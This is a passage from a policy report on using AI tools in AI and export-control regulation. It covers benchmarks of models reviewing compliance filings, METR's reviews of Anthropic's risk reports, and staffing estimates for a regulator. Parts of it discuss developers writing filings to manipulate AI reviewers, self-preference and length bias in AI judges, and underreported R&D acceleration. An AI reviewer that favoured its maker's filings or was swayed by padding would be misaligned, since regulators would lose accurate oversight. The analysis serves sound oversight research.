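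| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, reviewed every year; a public report with each new model; regular summaries to the state of the risks from models used inside the company | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A public safety framework and other disclosures close to California's | Within 72 hours |

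SB 53's main duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In Europe, companies that signed a voluntary code of practice send a safety framework and a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

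A model can most easily check whether a filing is complete. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover, including how the company protects its models from theft, and software can look for each one. But a company can pass this check by having its own AI write a paragraph under every heading.

Comparing a filing with earlier ones is more useful. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) as "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reviewing model would flag that change. It could also detect less obvious ones, such as a test that the company reported in one filing and left out of the next.

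A model could also compare a developer's claims with public test results, but only for models the public can use. Companies run stronger models internally for months before releasing them, and they never release some of them.

AI review would not save much reading time, because there are so few large developers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained mildly in *Anthropic Risk Report* about having to read 186 pages every so often. If ten developers each filed two reports of that length a year, a careful official reading 20 pages an hour would need 186 hours to read them all, less than an eighth of one employee's working year. An AI reviewer might catch things that a tired official would miss, but it would hardly allow the regulator to cut a post.

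### How closely models match legal experts

The best-known test of AI as a compliance reviewer concerns a different part of the AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Makers must assess whether these systems comply before selling them. By some estimates, an assessment takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

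Almost no real documents of this kind are public, so *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used a small OpenAI model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems. The systems had eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act, on subjects such as risk management and human oversight. The researchers told the model to make a third of the systems comply and to build a violation into each of the others.

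Six people with legal training, some of them still students, then rated the excerpts. Three of the six read each excerpt and scored the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The raters mostly found the documents realistic.

Ten language models did the same task with nearly the same instructions. The researchers compared each model's scores with the median expert score using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

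| Model | Agreement with the median expert (weighted kappa) | Average difference from the expert score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.23 points stricter |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.07 points stricter |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.24 points more lenient |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.46 points more lenient |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.15 points stricter |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.74 points more lenient |

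Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no special training, came within one point of the median expert on 113 of the 120 documents. All ten models tested are now more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better.

The experts agreed with one another only moderately. Their score on a related measure of agreement was 0.651, which the researchers considered too low for strong conclusions. One expert gave a credit-scoring document a 1, while the other two each gave it a 5. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict rater and one unusually lenient one. A median of three scores smooths out each expert's quirks and is easier to match than any single expert's scores, so these figures don't establish that Gemini is more reliable than a lawyer.

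Leniency is a more serious error than harshness for a regulator, because staff may never see a violation that the software passes. The smallest OpenAI reasoning model in the test, o3 mini, gave a higher score than the median expert on 54% of the documents and a lower one on 2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall.

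The test also made the reviewer's job easier than it would be in practice, because each document described the violation. A company that had skipped a safety test would be unlikely to write that down. AIReg-Bench therefore measures only whether a model can recognise a violation it reads about. It also doesn't cover the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, though Marino and colleagues suggest adding them.

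### Bias towards long answers and familiar writing

Language models can also favour a document for reasons unrelated to compliance. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, lengthened answers by adding reworded copies of their existing points. Two of the three models tested preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while the third, GPT-4, did so only 9% of the time. A regulator would want a reviewer that is rarely swayed by padding, since developers could easily pad their filings.

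Models may also overrate their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When they trained models to recognise their own text better, this bias grew stronger. The models in both studies are several generations old, so a regulator would have to repeat the tests on any model it planned to use.

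AIReg-Bench offers weak evidence on whether OpenAI's models favour one another's writing, because an OpenAI model wrote all the documents. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and o3 mini were lenient towards the documents, but o3 and GPT-5 were slightly stricter than the experts. If the models do favour one another's writing, the effect was too small or irregular to show up here. A proper test would need models from several companies to describe the same violations.

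Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documents to manipulate an AI reviewer. A regulator would have to assume that some will try, and would need people to read a random sample of the filings that passed.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of them with different amounts of access, so these reviews give a good idea of what a reader can and can't find in a filing.

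In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found the evidence inadequate and said that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model.

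A good AI reviewer could probably have raised those objections from the text alone. But METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A reviewer would normally need the survey responses, not just Anthropic's summary, to find that mistake.

The August report was harder to judge from outside. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

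METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference is small, and "less than two" may even have been correct, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

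Careful reading would not have revealed the private estimate, and public test results would not have helped much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have believed that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models made that explanation much harder to believe.

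METR obtained those scores for a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff also examined training records and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

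The figure is uncertain even with this access. METR's main calculation used an index that combines many test scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the old one. An AI reviewer with the same data would have had to make the same choices about how to analyse it.

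Interviews added information that no filing contained. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now tried far more of them. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR reasonably treated these estimates as very loose evidence, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

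The study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week each, that is 1,100 hours, more than a hundred times as long as an official would need to read the August report. A repeat would probably be faster, but this study covered only one kind of risk at one company.

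### Using AI on a company's internal records

AI probably saves an investigator more time on a company's internal records than on its filings. METR used AI mostly for data analysis, and Anthropic's staff have used it to search old conversations.

In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not covered chats by its contractors. The Next Web puts the number of chats at 133 million. Automatic screening flagged 1,197 transcripts and narrowed them to 62 for staff to read, and staff also read a sample of 30. The software let staff cover far more chats than they could have read themselves, but it didn't replace the staff.

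The sample has only 30 transcripts. Even if all of them came from the 1,135 flagged transcripts that the software had ruled out, and all were harmless, up to about one in ten of the others could still have been harmful. A regulator relying on a result like this would want to draw its own, larger sample. It would also depend on the company to admit the problem, since a reviewing model can't search records that the company hasn't disclosed.

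### Assessors who work inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside assessors work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station in large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

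The table compares these terms with those of two earlier reviews: METR's study of acceleration, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) lighter review of the August report's section on misalignment.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Access | The company's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Three METR contributors | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
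| Acceleration study, August to October 2026 | About 2.5 full-time METR staff | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Embedded assessors at Anthropic | Six METR staff | Similar to an employee's | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four organisations | An agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

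The redactions in the acceleration study are the main weakness of this approach. Anthropic said the redactions would keep confidential information from helping other developers go faster, which is a legitimate concern. But readers now have to take METR's word for the study's central conclusion instead of Anthropic's. This is limited progress, because METR is more independent than Anthropic but readers still can't check the conclusion themselves.

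The assessors also depend on the company's goodwill. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. METR took no payment, but one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

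A regulator could avoid some of these problems if it had the legal power to demand records and read them without redactions. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to do this by subpoena. But a regulator would still need people to use those powers. If it placed six examiners in each of five companies, it would need 30 examiners, even if AI read the filings faster.

### When the reviewer comes from a company under review

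Most of the strongest language models come from companies that a regulator would supervise. If an agency used Claude to review Anthropic's filings, or Gemini to review Google's, it would be judging the company partly with software that the company had made.

Even if the company rigged nothing, its model might favour text that the same model had helped to write. It may well also miss weaknesses in a filing that it had missed while drafting it. The supplier could also change the model between two filings, and the regulator then couldn't tell whether a new verdict reflected the filing or the change in the model.

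Developers also wouldn't want their filings to pass through a competitor's servers, because the filings may describe unreleased models and security weaknesses. The agency could run the competitor's model on its own machines, if the competitor allowed it, or use a model with freely downloadable weights. Either way, it would need engineers to maintain the system.

A regulator could catch more false statements by having two models from different companies review each filing. If each model missed 10% of false statements and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. But models learn from similar text and tend to make similar mistakes. If the second model missed half of the statements that the first one missed, both would miss 5%. Staff could measure the overlap by planting known errors in test filings.

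Staff could also test for favouritism by submitting the same filing under different company names. If the scores changed, the model would be unsuitable. This test wouldn't reveal a preference for a familiar writing style, so staff would also have to have other models reword the filings. These experiments take little work, but someone has to repeat them with every new version of the model.

Even the research on AI reviewers depends on AI companies. Google's research awards supported AIReg-Bench, and OpenAI subsidised the computing. METR used Anthropic's models for free in its study of Anthropic. This doesn't show that anyone distorted the results, and METR could have checked its calculations with another company's model. But the risk is similar to relying on a chip designer to vouch for its own chips.

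### When AI lets companies file more

AI also makes documents easier to produce. Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, are an early example. Its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026. The two previous editions drew about 800, according to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), so submissions have at least doubled.

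The committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It limited each author to five submissions, publicly listed authors' names on their submissions and asked for a video of an author explaining the work. A reviewer can't easily tell from a fluent paper whether its authors understand it, but may be able to tell from the explanation.

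The number of safety filings will probably grow slowly, because companies have less reason than academics to submit as many documents as possible and only a few are large enough for SB 53's main duties to apply. But each filing could become much longer if developers answered every question with hundreds of pages of accurate but unimportant detail. If the 20 yearly reports in the earlier example became ten times as long, reading them would take 1,860 hours, or slightly more than one full-time job. Officials could still manage that, but they might miss an important paragraph.

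Export licensing is more exposed to a rise in AI-written filings, because the Bureau of Industry and Security already receives tens of thousands of applications a year. If companies used AI to file twice as many and the bureau used AI to halve the staff time spent on each, its staff would have as much work as before.

A regulator could copy some of STOC's rules. It could limit the length of filings and make a named executive answer for each one, as is required for power companies' emissions data. It could also ask the engineers who ran a test to explain it in person. These meetings would take staff time, but they would discourage companies from filing text that nobody at the company had read.

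### The case for automated compliance

Cheaper compliance may also make safety rules easier to accept, since the usual objection is that they cost companies money and slow innovation. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI will soon do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. As it does, the same rule will cost less to follow, and legislators will have less reason to fear regulating too early.

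*AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* proposes laws whose requirements depend on whether AI tools can reliably do the compliance work. For example, legislators could pass a reporting duty now but have it take effect only once the tools could prepare the reports. This might particularly help start-ups, which can't spread the cost of a legal department over billions of dollars of revenue. Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discuss that problem in the podcast *Scaling Laws*.

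O'Keefe and Frazier point out that companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated information, and that many agencies lack the resources to hold them to account. Software that updated a filing whenever a test result changed would prevent many honest mistakes, so officials could spend their time on deliberate misreporting.

The proposal works best for paperwork. AI can draft a report on a dangerous capability and, increasingly, run the tests behind it. But a company that finds a serious problem may still have to delay its product or restrict who can use it. Those consequences are what give a company a reason to hide the problem, and making reports easier to produce doesn't reduce them.

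Waiting for the tools could also make the rules take effect too late, because the progress that makes AI better at compliance also makes it more capable of causing harm. Suppose the tools become reliable 18 months after a law passes. If developers are improving their models at twice the earlier pace, as METR estimates for Anthropic, they would make as much progress before the rule took effect as they used to make in three years. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that nobody knows when the automation will arrive, and that hard choices between safety and innovation will remain until it does.

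Someone would also have to decide when the tools were good enough. The companies that build the best tools would bear the new duties, and they could argue for years that the tools weren't ready. A regulator would need its own tests, similar to AIReg-Bench but with real filings and the evidence behind them. It would also need experts to settle disputes about the results.

In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that companies will be able to comply fast enough only if algorithms monitor and steer their AI systems throughout development and use. Researchers haven't yet specified how these algorithms should work. If the algorithms also produced signed records, a regulator could check the records directly instead of a company's description of them, much as the EPA checks hourly readings from smokestacks. The regulator would then need engineers to check that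 the algorithms measured the right things, and the power to visit companies whose records looked implausibly good.

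## The cases compared: a staffing estimate for one regulator

None of the seven cases includes a count of staff doing the same work before and after a tool arrived. American power plants got their monitors as part of a new programme, and the FDA introduced Elsa just after it lost thousands of employees. Any estimate of how many posts a tool would save therefore depends on assumptions, but the cases show what work each tool leaves for staff and what new work it creates.

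| Case | Task automated | In use? | Measured effect on staff | New work | Whom the regulator must trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location pings | Confirming roughly where a chip is | Not yet required by law | None; simulations compared only cost and chips found | Clearing flags, keeping a register of chips | The chip designer and whoever runs the servers |
| Cloud records | Estimating a customer's compute and what it is for | Records yes; classifiers only in experiments | None | Finding out who owns the customer, clearing flags | Cloud providers |
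| Chip meters and licences | Counting operations and stopping at a limit | No working prototype | None | Issuing licences, guarding keys, checking seals | The chip designer, the factory and the key holders |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the tool that followed the backdoor dispute | Showing auditors where a customer's chips are | Yes, on more than 100,000 chips | None | Audits, site visits, compliance posts at Nvidia | Nvidia |
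| Pollution monitors | Recording emissions and air quality | Yes, since 1995 at US power plants | No earlier staff to compare; fewer than 50 EPA employees covered about 3,550 units | Certifying monitors, answering companies' questions | Plant owners, testers and station operators |
| The FDA's Elsa | Searching and summarising drug applications | Yes, since June 2025 | No independent measurement | Checking the output, keeping records of its use | The model's supplier |
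| AI review of safety filings | Finding gaps and contradictions | Tested on invented documents | None; there is little reading to save | Testing each new model, examining the evidence inside companies | The developer and the model's supplier |

In every case, people still deal with the exceptions. IAPS, for example, would use pings as a first line of detection and follow up odd results with a video or on-site inspection. The tools also tend to move work from the regulator to the companies, so an agency's headcount can fall while the total number of people working on compliance rises. Power companies pay for their own monitors and testers, and Martin reports that Nvidia plans to apply the Commerce Department's remote-access rules to its business worldwide.

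The cases differ most in how hard people try to defeat the tool. Nearly every American power plant had enough allowances, while many Chinese cities had been under-reporting their pollution. Chip smugglers are even harder to police, because they are already breaking the law and can change their methods when one fails.

Tools already in use also don't cover everything. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has not said when its new requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The signed reports behind Fleet Intelligence work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so an inspector would need another way to check a rack of H100s in the same building. Signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to CSET, so a company could move its chips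 to another data centre across town and still pass.

### Why measurements are easier to automate than judgements

Suppose a power plant reports that it emitted two tons of sulphur dioxide in an hour. Software can compare that figure with the heat and electricity the plant produced. If the reading is missing, the rules require a high estimate in its place. At the end of the year, the penalty is calculated by multiplication. These steps require human judgment only if something looks wrong.

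But when an AI developer claims that its model poses a "low" risk, even someone with the full test results has to decide whether the tests were hard enough and how much risk counts as low.

EPA can also set a limit on a monitor's error, because a separate instrument shows what the reading should have been. No instrument can do this for a judgement, so when the legal experts in the AIReg-Bench study disagreed, the researchers could not measure who was right. A regulator can usefully measure how often an AI reviewer agrees with its staff, but the software may be copying their mistakes.

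This advantage helps more with a compute cap than with a licence, so if a regulator handles both, its work on the cap will be better suited to automation.

### A formula for the number of staff

A simple formula covers both kinds of work:

staff = (hours on items people handle + hours clearing machine flags + hours following up real violations) ÷ hours per staff-year + people who run the system

Here the hours on follow-up also include judging risk and deciding penalties. As in the earlier estimates, one employee works 1,600 hours a year.

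A hypothetical regulator has 300 staff, close to the present size of BIS's enforcement unit. In this example, 120 of the regulator's staff carry out routine checks, 75 read filings, and 105 investigate, judge and punish. We assume that tools remove 80% of the routine checking and 40% of the work on filings, and that the regulator hires 20 engineers to run them.

| Work | Before | With tools | With tools and twice the follow-up |
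| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine checks | 120 | 24 | 24 |
| Filings | 75 | 45 | 45 |
| Investigation, judgement and penalties | 105 | 105 | 210 |
| Running the system | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 300 | 194 | 299 |

The original 300 staff work 480,000 hours a year. The tools cut the hours needed to 278,400, or 174 people. Adding the engineers brings the total to 194 staff, 106 fewer than before, a reduction of about a third.

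If the tools also find enough extra violations to double the third group's work, the total is 299 and they no longer reduce staffing. They would still be worth having, because the regulator would catch far more offenders with the same number of staff.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Every input in this example is an assumption. The cases offer some evidence on most of them, but it is thin.

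| Assumption | Value | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split of the 300 staff | 120, 75 and 105 | None; BIS's published figures leave out the hours each task takes |
| Routine checks removed | 80% | CSET would keep a small number of physical inspections, but doesn't estimate posts |
| Filing work removed | 40% | In the invented example for Elsa, a reviewer who still read the sources could save at most 37% |
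| People who run the system | 20 | Fewer than 50 people ran the whole Acid Rain Program |
| Growth in follow-up work | None or 100% | BIS wants to more than double its enforcement unit even without compulsory location checks |

The assumption that tools remove 80% of routine checking matters most, because it accounts for 96 of the 126 posts cut. The 80% figure is probably too high for a regulator that has to check who is using the chips as well as where they are. If tools removed only half of the routine checking, the total would be 230 posts instead of 194.

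Estimates of what it takes to run the system vary widely. IAPS estimated that a ping network would cost at most $1 million, including several years of maintenance. That would pay five engineers for one year at an assumed $200,000 each. Tech Policy Press, in a sceptical article on tracking, expected useful location data to require vast infrastructure, international cooperation and intensive verification. Twenty engineers seems a fair guess for an agency that must also run compute accounting and an AI reviewer, but the number could easily be twice that, which would raise the total only to 214.

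How much follow-up work grows depends partly on how many violations nobody has noticed. If half of all smuggling is hidden, BIS would have to find every hidden scheme to double its cases. If 90% is hidden, it would only have to find one in nine. The more smuggling BIS already knows about, the more extreme it is to assume that cases will double.

Each new case can also take a long time. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace routes into China and map the ownership behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. A chip that failed to answer a ping might have pointed an investigator towards such a company, but someone would still have had to trace the routes and the ownership.

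The regulator doesn't have to pursue every case, though. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the broad aim of export enforcement is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling is impossible. An agency with that aim could keep its 105 investigators and give them better cases. It would then have 194 staff and a long list of known violations it had decided not to pursue, a decision that might be hard to defend to Congress.

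### Changing the false-alarm rate

The total of 194 assumes that staff spend no time clearing false alarms, but in any real system they would spend some. Suppose instead that the tools make 10 million automatic checks a year and that staff need two hours to clear each false alarm (both numbers are invented).

| Share of checks that raise a false alarm | False flags a year | Staff needed to clear them | Total staff |
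| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | about 1 | about 195 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 12.5 | about 207 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 62.5 | about 257 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 125 | 319 |

An error rate of about 0.85% would wipe out the saving, even with no increase in real cases. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, this regulator would therefore need more staff than it started with.

These rates are within the range researchers have found. Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of data-centre power gave false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%, although these were per computing job. Switched-off chips could make the false-alarm rate for location checks much higher.

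Demanding stronger evidence for each flag would lower these figures, but the regulator would miss more violations. Letting companies investigate first would also lower them, but would give a dishonest company time to invent an explanation.

### Changing the share of companies that resist

Some companies will disable a tool, feed it false data or refuse to install it. Suppose that staff have to check these companies by hand, and that every company created the same amount of work before the tools arrived. The table again assumes no false alarms. In the middle column, a resisting company takes as much work as it did before the tools. In the last column, it takes twice as much, because staff no longer trust its records.

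| Share of companies that resist | Total staff, same checking as before | Total staff, twice the checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 195 | about 197 |
| 10% | about 207 | about 226 |
| 25% | about 226 | about 274 |
| 50% | 257 | about 355 |

With twice the checking, the saving disappears once a third of companies resist. The cases don't show which row is most likely for AI. Only about 0.1% of American power-plant units exceeded their allowances in 2004, while reported pollution rose after automation in more than 70% of the Chinese cities.

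The largest AI developers and cloud companies would probably behave more like the power plants, since they have a lot to lose. The same isn't true of small resellers. Kondi describes China's ability to obtain restricted chips as "sustained and adaptive", helped by gaps between countries' enforcement systems. A regulator could have few resisters among the companies it licenses and many among companies it has never heard of, and the table would not include the unknown companies.

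An honest company can have the same effect on staffing if its chips are too old for the tool. If a quarter of the regulator's sites had only older chips, inspectors would have to keep visiting those sites.

Problems that look small individually can add up. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and 10% of companies need twice the checking, the regulator needs just under 240 staff. It has still cut about a fifth of its posts, but a 60% increase in follow-up work would now cancel that reduction.

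### Could deterrence reduce the work?

The projection that follow-up work doubles assumes that people break the rules as often as before, even though the regulator catches more of them. AI Frontiers argues that an early signal of suspicious activity would let BIS act faster and increase smugglers' risk of being caught, so fewer would try. This is a serious objection to the estimate of 299 staff.

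If the regulator catches twice the share of violations, but violations fall by half, the number of cases stays the same and the total returns to 194. If violations fall by a quarter, the total is about 247. If they fall by three quarters, the third group needs half its original staff and the total drops to about 142. That last figure is somewhat too low, because fewer violations don't mean fewer licence applications to judge.

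The amount of smuggling that a better tool would deter depends partly on how likely punishment already is. Suppose a smuggler who cares only about money expects to make $1 million from a shipment and to lose $5 million if punished. Raising the chance of punishment from 5% to 10% increases the expected loss from $250,000 to $500,000, so the shipment is still worth the risk. Raising it from 15% to 30% increases the loss from $750,000 to $1.5 million, so the smuggler gives up.

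Deterrence here depends on the chance of punishment, and a ping only raises the chance of detection. A regulator that finds twice as many violations but has no one to investigate the new ones will punish no more people than before. It would have to hire investigators first and wait for deterrence to reduce their work later. Cutting their posts in advance, because the tools are expected to deter smugglers, would remove the threat of punishment that deters them.

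Punishment also has to reach the right people. Transformer described vendors openly selling controlled H100s at a market in Shenzhen, where American agents can't arrest anyone. The regulator would instead have to deter their suppliers, such as a distributor in Singapore with assets to lose. But those suppliers might switch to chips that lack the tool, or to a country with weaker enforcement, rather than give up the trade.

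The Acid Rain Program, which had nine monitoring cases in ten years, is the most encouraging example. But chips, unlike power plants, can be moved to another country under a false name, so a chip regulator should expect less deterrence from the same quality of monitoring.

### From inspectors to engineers and auditors

Even if the total barely changes, the regulator will need staff with different skills. Between the first and last columns of the staffing table, it loses 96 posts in routine checking and 30 in reading filings, and gains 105 in investigation and 20 in engineering. The headcount falls by one, but 126 people have to retrain or leave. The share of staff who investigate, judge and punish rises from 35% to 70%.

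An inspector who has learned to recognise forged delivery papers could become a good investigator within a year or two, but few inspectors could learn to examine chip firmware for a hidden function. O'Gara and colleagues add that hardware mechanisms will have to work with many chip designs and cluster layouts, so an engineer who has mastered one system will have to keep learning others.

The regulator also needs auditors to test the tools. They shouldn't report to the engineers who run the system, who would look bad if it failed. In the example, the 20 posts would have to cover both engineers and auditors, or the auditors would have to come from the 24 people still doing routine checks.

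Companies are competing for the same skills. At the end of November, Nvidia was still considering outside candidates for its new post of chief compliance officer, according to Voltgrid News. A regulator would be recruiting similar people but offering government pay.

Engineers usually cost more than inspectors, so payroll falls by less than the number of posts. If each engineer costs twice as much as any other employee, the 194 staff cost as much as 214 non-engineers. The regulator would then cut its posts by 35% but its payroll by only 29%, not counting the cost of any software or equipment.

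The savings would also be delayed. A careful regulator would keep its inspectors while it compared the tools' results with the inspectors' findings, perhaps for a year. During that time it would employ all 300 of its original staff plus the 20 engineers.
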